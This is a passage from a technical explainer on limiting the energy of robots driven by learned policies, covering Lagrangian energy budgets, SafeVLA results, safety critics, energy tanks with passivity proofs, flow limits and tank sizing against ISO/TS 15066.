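where β is a small step size. If the budget is 60 J, the policy averages 100 J and β is 0.001, then λ rises by 0.04. It continues to rise while the average is over budget, and it falls when the average is under. (The update printed in *ECO* has the opposite sign, which would make energy cheaper for a policy that was overspending. Its text and results describe the multiplier rising, so a builder should use the version above.)

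But the policy still learns from a penalty weighted by λ, and if the final λ is low enough, the shove at the bench still increases the policy's total reward. The policy also has no incentive to use less energy than the budget allows, because λ falls towards zero whenever energy use is under budget.

As in Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy's average energy use can be low even if a rare run uses a lot. If the constraint limits average motor energy to 1 J per run, a policy that uses 0.5 J in 99 runs and 50 J in one meets it, with an average of 0.995 J. In the 50 J run, the motors put out more than twice the 24 J that the arm carries at its top speed.

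Limiting average absolute energy also limits how often a run can use a lot of it. Absolute energy can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the true average is below 1 J, fewer than one run in 50 can reach 50 J. This does not work for signed energy. A designer who wants a tighter limit on rare events can change the cost function, for instance to 1 for any run that uses more than 1 J and 0 for any other. A budget of 0.001 then allows one such run in a thousand, which would exclude the policy above, but it still would not limit how much energy that run uses.

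### An energy budget on a real humanoid

*ECO* compares a learned energy constraint with a penalty on the same robot, BRUCE, a humanoid that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. The purpose was to save energy, not to protect people. The policy sends target joint positions 100 times a second. *ECO* measures energy use as the sum of the absolute powers of the leg motors, and a second constraint keeps the gait symmetrical.

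For the comparison, the team trained policies with an ordinary energy penalty at nine different weights, from 0.001 to 0.1. None gave a satisfactory result. The low weights barely reduced energy use, and the high ones made the robot unstable, and it fell often.

The team also had to search for a good budget, but they could set it in joules, a physical unit. A policy trained with a penalty used about 100 J in a 24-second run at 0.1 m/s, so they tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J. They chose 60 J, an average of 2.5 W, as the best compromise between energy and stability. Training then converged on about 60 J for all three multiplier step sizes they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, which is good evidence that a constraint is easier to tune than a penalty.

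On the real robot, the constrained policy used an average of 1.75 W, compared with 3.91 W for the policy trained with a penalty and 9.12 W for model predictive control, which plans each movement by solving an optimization problem with a model of the robot. To make the comparison fair, the team chose runs with similar speeds, between 0.122 and 0.126 m/s. The constrained policy's power use varied widely, by ±0.85 W, so the upper end of its range was about 2.6 W, slightly over the budget.

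Before that, the team had moved the trained policy from Isaac Gym, the training simulator, to two other simulators. The table gives the average power over ten 10-second runs.

| Target speed (m/s) | Budget (W) | Isaac Gym (W) | MuJoCo (W) | Gazebo (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.15 | 2.9 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 2.97 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.51 |

In Gazebo, the policy went slightly over budget at both of the higher speeds, by about 2% and 6%. It still used much less power than the policy trained with a penalty, which drew 4.39 W and 5.18 W. But the robot was doing the same task, with no added obstacles or people, and the change of simulation software alone raised its power use by a third at 0.15 m/s.

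The constrained policy also walked with straighter knees and lower knee torque. The team take this as a sign of lighter steps, but they could not measure contact force directly because BRUCE has no precise force sensors under its feet.

They then tried adding limits on self-collision, the speed of the feet at contact and the height of each step. With five constraints, runs ended much sooner, and none of the three training methods they compared brought self-collision within its limit. They suggest the network could not easily work out from joint angles where the parts of the body were in space. They also point out that costs with small values tend to converge slowly alongside larger ones. Both problems would probably affect a constraint on hitting people, because contact would be rare in training and joint angles carry no information about where a person is standing.

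### The same method on a vision-language-action model

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same Lagrangian method to a much larger policy, a vision-language-action model that controls a mobile robot in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or find one and then pick it up. The cost was a count of safety violations, which included getting stuck in corners, hitting something the robot had seen earlier, knocking over fragile or precariously placed items, and touching dangerous equipment such as a stove. A light brush therefore counted as much as a hard collision, and none of the categories concerned a person. The team accept that real use would need costs weighted by severity.

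They set the budget at 20% of the cost reached by a policy trained only for the task, and also trained a version with a fixed penalty. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
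| Find and pick up | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the constraint reduced violations by about 84% compared with training for the task alone, without lowering the success rate. The fixed penalty did not help with picking up objects, and it lowered the success rate on the other two tasks. In a separate test of several fixed penalties, every penalty that met the cost limit gave a lower success rate than the adjustable multiplier.

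The rare, bad runs also improved, which a limit on the average cost does not guarantee. In the cost distribution that Zhang and colleagues plot, no run of the constrained policy had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth that of the policy trained only for the task.

When the team used the same method but trained in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, violations in the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run, slightly more than with the fixed penalty. A designer with limited time might gain more from adding hands, tools and clutter to the simulation than from refining the training method.

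#### Results under changed conditions

The budget for the search task was about 2.3 violations per run. The average rose from 1.9 to 3.1 when the team changed the colours in the homes, to 2.5 with different lighting, to 3.0 with different materials and to 3.2 with all of these changes at once. All four averages are over budget, but the highest is only about a quarter of what the policy trained for the task alone averaged in unchanged homes.

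Changes to the instructions had a similar effect. Garbled text cut the success rate from 87% to 30%, but the robot still averaged 2.5 violations. Restructured sentences hardly affected success, yet violations rose to 4.0. On practically impossible tasks, the constrained policy averaged 2.2 violations, against 72 for the policy trained only for the task. In a separate set of 81 scene types, including shops and hospitals, the constrained policy averaged 1.0 violations and the other policy 10.5.

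The cautious behaviour therefore carried over well to new conditions, but the budget did not. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They present this as a demonstration and give no violation counts.

### Predicting violations before they happen

The multiplier reacts to an average over many runs, so it can't tell training which moment in a run was dangerous. A safety critic can. It is a second network that looks at the current state and a proposed action and estimates the risk of a violation later on. *Recovery RL* (2020) defines that risk as

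Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where c is 1 if the present state is a violation and 0 if it is not, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is slightly below one. If the critic's estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over from the one doing the task.

The estimate combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. With γ at 0.95, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.60, the same as a 60% chance of a collision now. A collision that is certain in 50 steps, which is one second at 50 steps a second, has a value of only 0.08. A designer who sets the alarm at 0.1 would therefore get less than a second's warning of a certain collision.

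*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a critic to improve on *SafeVLA*. It argues that training on expected cost often leaves some violations in place or makes the policy too cautious. Its critic estimates the region from which the robot can still stay safe. Inside that region, training pursues the task reward, and near the edge it teaches the policy to recover. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average, with a success rate 0.13 higher than *SafeVLA*'s. The critic learns from another model's safety scores for camera images, which are based on a written rubric, so it inherits that model's mistakes.

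Training with either a critic or a constraint requires examples of failure. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that constrained training without a world model suffers from unsafe exploration, meaning that the robot does dangerous things to learn their cost. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it would on a real arm beside a worker. *SafeDojo* instead trains on costs predicted by a video world model, a network that forecasts the camera's view after each action. A critic can also keep running after training, but its output is still a learned estimate, which may be wrong about a gloved hand if there were none in its training data.

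### What the trained robot can promise

After training, the robot receives only the network's weights, without the multiplier or the budget. Nothing on board compares the energy it uses with the 60 J or 1 J budget that the designer chose. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes *SafeVLA* for this, arguing that such training improves safety but provides no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot runs.

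A builder can still measure the finished policy and report its average energy use, or how often it used more than a set amount, for a stated robot, task and set of conditions. The result also depends on the low-level controller. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, energy use in deployment depended less on the energy term in the reward than on the controller gains and the easier range of tasks. A builder who raises the gains to stiffen the arm after training therefore needs to measure its energy use again.

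## Enforcing an energy limit in the controller

At every command, the controller can calculate how much energy the motors have put into the arm and compare the total with a set limit, a check that a trained network lacks. Once the total reaches the limit, the controller can reduce or cut the torque. The usual method is an energy tank, and proving that the tank works means proving passivity.

### Passivity and contact with an unknown body

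A robot is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that something outside has supplied. If a person pushes on the tool with force F while the tool moves at speed v, the power supplied is F times v, and the condition is

E(t) − E(0) ≤ ∫ F v dt

where E is all the energy stored in the arm and its controller, and the integral runs from the start to time t.

An impedance controller with a fixed target and a fixed stiffness meets this condition. Someone who pulls the tool 10 cm off target against a stiffness of 200 N/m stores 1 J in the virtual spring, which returns at most 1 J when they let go. If the policy raises the stiffness to 800 N/m while the person is still holding the tool, the spring then stores 4 J, including 3 J that the person never supplied. Moving the target another 10 cm away at the original stiffness also raises the stored energy to 4 J.

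Passivity is useful because it carries over to whatever the robot touches. Suppose a passive robot touches a passive body, such as a cushion or a limp arm. The forces on the two are equal and opposite, so if the contact does work W on the robot, it does work −W on the body:

ΔE_robot ≤ W and ΔE_body ≤ −W, so ΔE_robot + ΔE_body ≤ 0

The combined energy of the robot and the body it touches can't grow, so bouncing or shaking between them can't build up. This holds whatever the body's mass or stiffness, which can't be known in advance when a robot works near people.

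*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof of the converse, that any robot that is not passive can be made unstable by some passive environment. That environment need not resemble a hand or a bench. Califano and colleagues question whether passivity makes sense as a requirement for every task, since walking, for example, needs a steady supply of energy. They also reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety. The same equations give a limit on the energy that the motors can add, which is more useful for the worker at the bench.

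### Building the tank

Zanella, Palli and colleagues start from the arm's energy balance:

dE/dt = τᵀω + Fᵀv − ωᵀDω

τᵀω is the motor power summed over the joints, and Fᵀv is the power from whatever is touching the tool. The last term is the power lost to friction, which is never negative, and D contains the friction coefficients. E is the arm's kinetic energy plus its potential energy from gravity and any springs.

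Without the motor term the arm would be passive, because friction only removes energy. The tank balances the motor term with a second store, a number z in the controller that stands for an energy e = ½z². If w is the torque that the policy and its low-level controller ask for, the link between tank and arm is

τ = (w / z) × z = w

dz/dt = −wᵀω / z

By the first line, the motors apply exactly the torque requested. The second line sets how fast the tank drains. Multiplying it by z gives

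de/dt = −wᵀω

so every joule that the motors put into the arm comes off the tank. When the two balances are added, the motor terms cancel:

d(E + e)/dt = Fᵀv − ωᵀDω ≤ Fᵀv

This is the passivity condition, with the tank's energy counted as part of the robot's. The tank is only a record of how much more energy the motors may use. The energy itself comes from the power supply.

The link fails when z reaches zero, because it divides by z. The controller therefore needs a cut-off at some small level ε:

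τ = w if e > ε, and τ = 0 otherwise

Califano and colleagues show that choosing another formula for the tank's energy doesn't avoid the cut-off. Some designers have tried this with formulas that never reach zero, such as an exponential. In the researchers' example, a force of 1 N pushes a 1 kg mass from rest, and the tank starts with 1 J. The mass has taken up the whole joule after 1.4 seconds whichever formula the controller uses. With the exponential, the tank's state z goes to minus infinity at that moment instead of reaching zero. A programmer can simply store the energy e itself and check it.

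The cut-off from Zanella, Palli and colleagues removes all torque, including torque that would slow the arm down. Califano and colleagues' version still passes any command that takes energy out of the arm, so the motors can brake. This seems clearly better near people, and it doesn't weaken the proof.

### Keeping the account step by step

A real controller works in steps. If it holds the torque constant during a step, the work done by the motors is exactly the torque times the distance each joint has turned. Zanella, Palli and colleagues use this to update the tank:

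e_next = e − max(0, wᵀ(q_next − q))

where q and q_next are the joint angles at the start and end of the step. The result doesn't depend on the length of the step, and the controller needs no measurement of speed, which is usually noisier than a measurement of angle.

Because the rule takes the maximum with zero, negative work does not refill the tank, and the tank's level never rises during a task. If the motors absorb 6 J while braking the arm, the level stays the same. But the rule adds up the work from all the joints before taking the maximum, so braking at one joint can offset driving at another.

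Suppose a single joint pushes with 8 N·m and turns 0.02 rad in each step, which uses 0.16 J. A tank that starts with 1 J has 0.84 J left after one step and 0.04 J after six. If ε is zero, the controller allows the seventh step because the tank isn't empty. That step also uses 0.16 J, so the tank ends at −0.12 J and the motors have delivered 1.12 J from a 1 J budget.

A controller that checks the tank only before each step can exceed its energy budget by up to one step's work. The excess is small here, but it grows with torque, speed and step length. One of the Franka's larger joints, pushing with its full 87 N·m at 1.5 rad/s, delivers about 2.6 J in 20 milliseconds. If the controller checks the tank only 50 times a second, the joint could deliver 3.6 J on a 1 J budget. At 1,000 checks a second, the excess is at most 0.13 J. A designer can prevent any excess by setting ε to the most work the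 motors can do in one step.

### Why the proof covers any policy

The proof for the sampled tank takes a few lines. Over one step, the arm's energy changes by the motors' work, minus the friction loss R, plus the work W done from outside:

E_next − E = wᵀ(q_next − q) − R + W

Adding the change in the tank gives

(E_next + e_next) − (E + e) = [wᵀ(q_next − q) − max(0, wᵀ(q_next − q))] − R + W

The two terms in the square brackets cancel if the motors did positive work, and the bracket is negative if they did negative work. R is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most W, as passivity requires.

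The result limits the arm's energy only because of the cut-off, which these lines leave out. The cut-off stops e from falling below zero by more than the overdraft. Without it, e could fall forever while E rose. Adding up all the steps then shows that the arm's energy can't exceed the sum of its starting energy, the tank's starting energy, the overdraft and any work done from outside.

The proof uses only the torque the motors applied and the angle the joints turned. The limit therefore holds in every run, whether the commands come from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator.

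For an arm moving freely in a horizontal plane, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) limits kinetic energy to the starting kinetic energy plus the tank's energy minus ε. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kg that starts from rest with 1 J available can therefore reach at most about 0.41 m/s at the tool. The passivity proof works for any finite amount of energy in the tank, so it doesn't determine how much the tank should hold.

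### Limiting the flow as well as the total

Limiting the total energy doesn't limit how fast the robot releases it. If the tank holds 10 J, the policy can release it all in one burst. The Franka joint from the last example could do this in less than 80 milliseconds, and the 12 kg arm would remain passive throughout, even though it would end up moving at about 1.3 m/s.

Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, saw this on a real arm. They gave the controller an energy tank holding 1 J and switched on a virtual spring whose target was some way off. The tank held enough energy for the whole change in stiffness, so the controller made the change at once and the arm moved fast. Later a person pulled the tool away from the target until the tank ran out, and the spring then switched on and off at high frequency (chattering).

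In a second test, in which the arm ran into a hard surface, Mühlbauer and colleagues measured 1.17 J of passivity violations with the tank and about 0.016 J with their own method. They count any energy beyond what is coming in at that moment as a violation, even if it was stored earlier, so the 1.17 J doesn't break the tank's own guarantee, but it does indicate how much stored energy a person nearby might receive. Their method stores no energy and lets the stiffness rise only as fast as damping removes energy. The drawback is that an arm at rest stays at rest until someone pushes it. To let the arm start by itself, they added 0.2 J that the controller could use at no more than 0.3 W, in effect a very small tank with a flow limit.

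A flow limit caps the power P that the motors may deliver. The controller multiplies the command by a factor α between 0 and 1:

τ = α w, with α = min(1, P_max / P, e / (P Δt))

Here P is the power that the full command would deliver, P_max is the flow limit and Δt is the length of a step. The second term in the brackets keeps the power under the limit, and the third keeps the next step from using more energy than the tank has left. If P is zero or negative, the command isn't adding energy and α is 1.

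The joint that pushes with 8 N·m and turns 0.02 rad in 20 milliseconds delivers 0.16 J, or 8 W. With a flow limit of 4 W, the second term is 0.5. If the tank has only 0.04 J left, the third term is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25. The controller uses the smaller factor and applies 2 N·m. If the joint turns another 0.02 rad, it uses exactly the last 0.04 J, so it doesn't overdraw the tank as it did with the simple cut-off. Multiplying all the joint torques by the same factor also keeps the tool pushing in the direction the policy chose.

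The controller has to predict P from the speed at the start of the step, so the actual power can still slightly exceed the limit. When the arm is at rest, the predicted power is zero, so the rule allows any torque. If the arm then accelerates its own 12 kg with a force of 100 N, the power reaches 0.8 W after 1 millisecond and 17 W after 20 milliseconds. A flow limit of a few watts therefore needs the fast loop too.

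The rule also works for other kinds of command. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model that changes the arm's compliance, the settings that determine how the arm yields to a push. The controller makes as much of each change as the energy in the tank allows. In *LocoPilot* (2026), a system for controlling a robot remotely, the tank limits the force that the operator feels through the controls. The controller leaves forces that absorb energy from the operator unchanged, and scales down a force only if it would use more energy over the next interval than the tank holds.

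#### Braking should not count against the limit

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula, but with the absolute value of the power. As a result, braking drains the tank, and the flow limit also weakens braking.

Suppose the 12 kg arm is moving at 1 m/s and the policy detects a hand. Braking with 120 N would stop the arm in 0.1 seconds and 5 cm, but the motors would at first have to absorb 120 W. If a 10 W limit applies to braking as well, the arm needs about 0.6 seconds and 40 cm to stop. The longer stop hardly matters in Huang and colleagues' tasks, which were pushing small boxes and sliding a tool through a maze. For an arm beside a person, the limit should apply only to power going into the arm.

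### Tanks that close gradually

A plain cut-off changes the torque from full to nothing in one step, which can cause chattering and wears the motors. Control barrier functions avoid the jump. A barrier function b is a quantity that is positive while the system is within its limits and zero at the edge. The controller keeps to the rule

db/dt ≥ −p b

where p is a positive constant. Far from the edge, b may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. The function is a *control* barrier function if some available command always satisfies the rule. At each step the controller looks for the command closest to the one requested that does so.

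For a tank, b can be the energy left above the floor, e − ε. Since the tank drains at the rate P, the rule becomes

P ≤ p (e − ε)

If p is 7 per second, the motors may deliver 7 W when 1 J is left and 0.7 W when 0.1 J is left. The arm slows down as the remaining energy runs low, and the tank never quite reaches its floor. *A Machine Learning approach to passivity-preserving safety-critical control* (Maiani, Baldisseri and Pietrabissa, 2026) describes an earlier tank of this kind.

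That rule alone still allows a burst of energy from a full tank. *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2024) therefore uses two barriers, one for the energy left and one for the flow. The tank's recorded flow follows the real flow with a short lag, set by a gain k. A small optimization, run 500 times a second on their Kuka arm, finds the power closest to the requested one that respects both barriers, and the controller scales the force to match.

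Because of the lag, the record can be wrong by up to P_max / k joules, and the tank's floor has to cover the error:

k > P_max / ε

With a gain of 100 per second and a flow limit of 10 W, the tank's energy floor must be above 0.1 J. A designer who wants to use a small tank down to the last few hundredths of a joule should check this condition, because the proof of passivity fails without it.

In one test, the arm pressed down on a surface with 10 N while sliding along it, then lost contact because of a planning error. Without an energy tank, the arm sped up until it hit the table. With 0.5 J available in the tank and a flow limit of 0.6 W, it slowed down and stopped smoothly. At 10 N, that flow limit takes effect when the tool moves faster than 6 cm/s.

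Michel and colleagues also compared their tank with a plain one on a task that used up the energy budget. Peak power was about twice as high with the plain tank, although neither tank had an effective flow limit in this test. In their tank, the barrier that protects the energy level had begun to reduce the power before the budget ran out.

They had less success with a flow limit that changed over time. To keep the arm's kinetic energy below 0.5 J, they recalculated the flow limit at every step from the energy still available. The kinetic energy stayed below 0.5 J, but the power briefly exceeded its limit a few times because the barrier is designed for a constant limit.

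Barrier functions are also a common way to keep a robot away from obstacles, and a builder may want this protection as well as an energy limit. Maiani and colleagues warn that adding such a safety filter to a passive controller doesn't in general keep it passive, because the filter can add energy. The tank should therefore come last, just before the motors, so that it also accounts for the filter's torques. However, an empty tank can then block a torque that would have moved the arm out of someone's way.

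### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that the torque in its equations is the torque at the joints. Cao, Tang and Li (2026), in *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton, and Two Failure Modes*, tested a similar assumption in simulation, on a knee joint that a motor drives through a spring. They limited the command to 60 N·m, but the spring delivered up to 73 N·m because the inner control loop overshot. Simple reductions of the limit didn't solve the problem. With that much overshoot, a tank that used the commanded torque would record 1 J when the motor had delivered about 1.2 J. An arm with torque sensors in its joints can use the measured torque instead, but then depends on the sensors' accuracy.

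On a real Franka Panda, Huang and colleagues found that the measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time while the tank was running. They attribute differences between the real robot and the simulation to sensor noise and to surfaces that stick and slip. But their rule scales the command according to the commanded force, so it limits what the tool does only indirectly. They checked the result with the measured force, which was bound to differ somewhat from the commanded force.

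The position sensor has to be at the motor. If there is a flexible gearbox between them, the motor can do work that the sensor doesn't register. Sensor noise also causes an error, though a safe one, because it makes the motor appear to use more energy than it does. Suppose a shoulder joint holds the 3 kg part still with 24 N·m, and its angle reading flickers by 0.0001 rad at every step. Half the steps appear to do 0.0024 J of positive work, and the other half appear to do the same amount of negative work, which isn't returned to the tank. At 1,000 steps a second, the tank loses 1.2 J every second while the arm stands still. The builder would have to ignore movements smaller than the noise and allow for the small error this introduces.

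For the energy account to be exact, the torque must also stay constant during each step. The controller therefore has to compute the energy inside the fast loop that updates the torque, not at the policy's slower rate.

The guarantee also depends on correct, well-tested code. If the code has the wrong sign for one joint, the controller counts energy used to drive that joint as energy recovered from braking, and the tank never empties however hard the joint works. Any routine that refills the tank also raises the total energy the robot can use, so the limit holds only between refills.

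#### A person who pushes back

A person's muscles supply energy, so a person is not a passive body. The proof accounts for this by raising the limit by W, the work done from outside. If someone shoves the arm with 20 N over 30 cm, the arm can carry 6 J more than the tank supplied. Zanella, Palli and colleagues note that contact can remain stable even with an active partner, as long as the robot loses at least as much energy as the partner adds.

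Refunds make a person's push more dangerous. Suppose the arm is pressing on a worker's hand with a steady 20 N, and the worker pushes the arm back by 10 cm, so the motors absorb 2 J. If the tank gives refunds, the policy can then use those 2 J to push the worker again. Califano and colleagues describe an overflow valve that discards energy once the tank reaches a set maximum. The valve limits the problem, while the rule without refunds removes it. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* instead routes energy from outside separately, so that it doesn't affect the limit.

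### Energy that bypasses the tank

The proof covers all the motors' work only if all of it goes through the energy tank, and in many published designs only part of it does. The table compares five of these designs.

| Tank | Work that it counts | Effect of braking on the tank | When it is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanella, Palli and colleagues | All joint torques | None | No torque |
| Califano and colleagues | The whole control command | Refills it | Only torques that absorb energy |
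| Michel and colleagues | The part of the force that could break passivity | Refills it | Force fades out |
| Huang and colleagues | Commanded force at the tool | Drains it | No force |
| Zhang, Solak and colleagues | The virtual spring | Refills it, up to a maximum | Stiffness can't rise |

The last row comes from *Towards Passive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025). When the tank is empty, the controller holds the stiffness constant and becomes an ordinary impedance controller. But the policy can still move the target by up to 3 cm at a time, and at the paper's highest stiffness of 1,000 N/m, each move stores up to 0.45 J in the spring. The flow limit still applies to that energy, but the limit on total energy no longer does.

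Mühlbauer and colleagues make a related choice by treating a moving target as an external energy source. This is reasonable when a human operator moves the target. But if a learned policy moves it, the robot can formally count as passive while the policy adds any amount of energy. Anyone judging such a robot should therefore check whether the energy counted as external includes any that the policy controls.

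Gravity is the largest energy term that tanks commonly leave out. Most arms have gravity compensation, a separate torque that holds up the weight of the arm and its load, and Michel and colleagues assume that it is already in place and leave it out of the tank's energy budget. When the arm lifts the 3 kg part by 50 cm, the part gains 15 J of potential energy, but none of it comes from the tank. If the gripper lets go, the part lands at about 3 m/s.

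The compensation can also do harm when its model of the load is wrong. If the part slips out and the controller doesn't detect it, the arm keeps pushing upwards with the extra 29 N that had supported the part. Over 20 cm, that force adds about 6 J to the arm, none of which comes from the tank.

Counting the gravity torque closes that path, but a tank of 1 J could then lift the part by only 3.4 cm, even ignoring the weight of the arm. At the cut-off, the controller would also remove the torque that holds the arm up, and the arm would fall on whatever was below it. Counting the torque also doesn't limit the energy of a part that is already high up when the task begins. The energy E in the proof includes height, so a robot can drop a heavy part on someone's hand without breaking the passivity condition. A designer has to limit that energy separately, by keeping loads low over places where people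 put their hands, or by fitting brakes and a gripper that hold when the power fails.

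## Choosing the size of the budget and what happens when it runs out

The passivity proof holds for any finite amount of energy in the tank, and the method's developers see this as a serious weakness. A tank holding 100 J could accelerate the 12 kg arm at the bench from rest to about 4 m/s, twice its top speed, so no single movement would empty it. The robot would be provably passive but no safer than before. Zanella, Palli and colleagues point out that a tank doesn't affect the commands until it runs out, so a very large one is only a trick for proving passivity. They call safety and passivity "distinct concepts".

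Califano and colleagues also object to a circular pattern in which some designers start with a passive controller, add a safety rule that breaks passivity, and then add a tank to restore it. If the safety rule already makes the robot safe, it is unclear why the robot needs the tank. Califano and colleagues would rather use tanks to monitor how much energy the robot uses and how fast, but this requires knowing what amounts and rates are normal.

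### Estimating the task energy

Task energy is the least energy the tank can start with for the robot to finish its task. Zanella, Palli and colleagues estimate it by running the trained policy repeatedly without the cut-off, 100 times in their experiments, and recording the energy the motors put in during each run. They take the largest total as the estimate and start the tank slightly above it. If the largest total were 20 J, the builder might start the tank at 21 J.

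The estimate applies only to the policy, controller and method of counting energy used to produce it. For the same movements, the measured task energy will be lower if the tank adds energy back during braking. A simulation with too little joint friction will underestimate the task energy.

A single odd run can determine the largest value in a sample, so a run in which the policy shoved a hand aside or flailed after dropping the part could set the budget for all the others. A builder should use only runs that went as intended, and check the few with the highest values before accepting them.

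The number of runs matters too. If the next run is of the same kind as the first 100, it has a 1 in 101 chance of using more energy than any of them. An arm that places a part every 30 seconds does 960 runs in an eight-hour shift, so a tank set at the maximum of those 100 runs would stop it needlessly nine or ten times. The builder needs 299 runs to be 95% sure that fewer than one run in 100 will exceed the maximum. A larger margin also reduces needless stops, but it gives the policy more energy to use when something goes wrong.

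### An empty tank as an alarm

If the tank starts with about as much energy as the task needs, running out is a sign that something unusual has happened. Zanella, Palli and colleagues tested this in simulation on a Franka Panda opening a door with a policy that someone else had trained. They set the tank to the measured task energy and applied an outside force to the arm. The tank ran out and limited the energy the policy could use, whereas without the tank, the policy's energy use kept growing. But they had chosen a force large enough to empty the tank, so the test doesn't show how small a disturbance would do so.

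The alarm is also slowest at the start of a task, when the tank is fullest. The policy may still have nearly 21 J left if the arm meets a hand in its first second of movement, but only 2 J if it meets the hand just before setting the part down.

One remedy is to supply the energy in instalments. In *A task-based post-impact safety protocol based on energy tanks*, Califano, van Dijk and Roozing (2022) feed energy into the tank as the task proceeds and treat unwanted energy flows as signs of a collision or a departure from the normal course. Suppose each stage of the bench task normally takes 2 J, and the controller allows 2.5 J for it and discards whatever is left at the end. The policy then never has more than 2.5 J available, even though the whole task may take 20 J.

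Their method assumes a predefined task. The University of Twente's *Energy based safety for passive robots performing active interaction tasks* outlines earlier work in the same line, in which the movement was computed in advance and a soft impedance controller corrected disturbances. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so its instalments need wider margins. Califano and colleagues doubt that such schedules suit every complex task, because a designer has to work one out for each case.

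### Refilling

A tank that never refills measures all the work the motors have done so far, while one that refills when the arm brakes measures roughly the energy the arm has now. Suppose the arm accelerates to 1 m/s and brakes to a stop ten times, and each acceleration takes 6 J. A tank that never refills has to supply 60 J. If braking returns all the energy, the tank never falls more than 6 J below its starting level.

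Zanella, Palli and colleagues forbid refilling the tank because they want to count the total energy spent, and because many machines can't recover braking energy. Refilling also makes the starting amount harder to choose. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues describe a controller whose tank collects the energy that damping removes. Its designers had to start the tank at the safe limit minus the elastic energy of all the controller's fixed springs.

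Other designs restrict the return of energy to the tank. The tank in *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) takes in no energy when its level is above an upper limit and releases none when it is below a lower one. *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses a tank to change the arm's apparent mass. It can block energy from these changes from entering the tank, because too much stored energy can make the arm unstable in practice.

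A robot with several controllers may need several tanks. In *Enabling passivity for Cartesian workspace restrictions*, Hjorth, Lachner and colleagues (2024) added virtual walls, which are regions where the controller pushes the arm's links back. With a single tank, the walls could drain the energy meant for the task, or keep refilling it while the task controller was adding energy. They therefore gave the walls a separate tank, which started at 15 J and had a floor of 0.5 J.

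That is a lot of energy to have available near a person, but the walls could draw no more than 0.175 W. At that rate the usable 14.5 J would last 83 seconds. The flow limit provides most of the protection here, and the size of the tank matters much less.

Starting a new task also refills the tank. If the software resets a 1 J tank every second, the policy can use 1 W indefinitely. A policy that can trigger the reset, for instance by signaling that the task is finished, has no limit on its total energy. The reset should depend on something outside the policy's control, such as an operator's button or a sensor that detects when the part is in place.

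### The task may need more than a person can take

Lifting the 3 kg part by half a metre takes

3 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m = 14.7 J

without counting the arm's own weight. That is about 28 times the 0.52 J that the tissue of a hand may absorb under the ISO limits for a short blow.

The comparison overstates the danger to a free hand, because a free hand recoils. But 14.7 J is still more than the 11 J that the arm itself is allowed to carry when it hits a free hand. If the policy used the whole budget to swing the arm sideways, the arm would reach about 1.6 m/s. If the hand is resting on the bench and can't recoil, 0.52 J is the right limit for the arm as well.

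If the budget excludes gravity compensation, lifting no longer drains it, but a budget on total work that is large enough for the task still can't keep a single collision gentle. For example, ten movements at 0.5 m/s use 15 J from a tank that doesn't recover energy when the arm slows down, though the arm's kinetic energy never exceeds 1.5 J. Keeping each collision gentle requires a limit on the arm's energy or speed at each moment.

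### A tank built on the ISO limit

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi designed such a limit in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. Their tank gives full refunds, so the arm's kinetic energy H and the tank's energy T always add up to the same amount:

H(t) + T(t) = H(0) + T(0)

The arm's energy can't exceed H(0) + T(0) − ε, where H(0) and T(0) are the initial energies of the arm and the tank, and ε is the minimum energy the tank must keep. The designer chooses T(0) so that this limit equals the energy limit for the nearest body part. If the policy's command would use too much energy, the controller scales the force down. The controller can change the limit during a movement by raising or lowering ε.

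Benzi and colleagues tested the design on a simulated KUKA arm moving between two positions. The part of a worker's body nearest the arm was first the chest, with an energy limit of 1.6 J, and then the shoulders, with a limit of 2.5 J. The tank started at 5.0 J, and its floor dropped from 3.4 to 2.5 J when the nearest body part changed. The arm stayed within both energy limits and at times moved faster than the speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s that they had calculated from the standard. They conclude that the standard's speed limit is generally too cautious.

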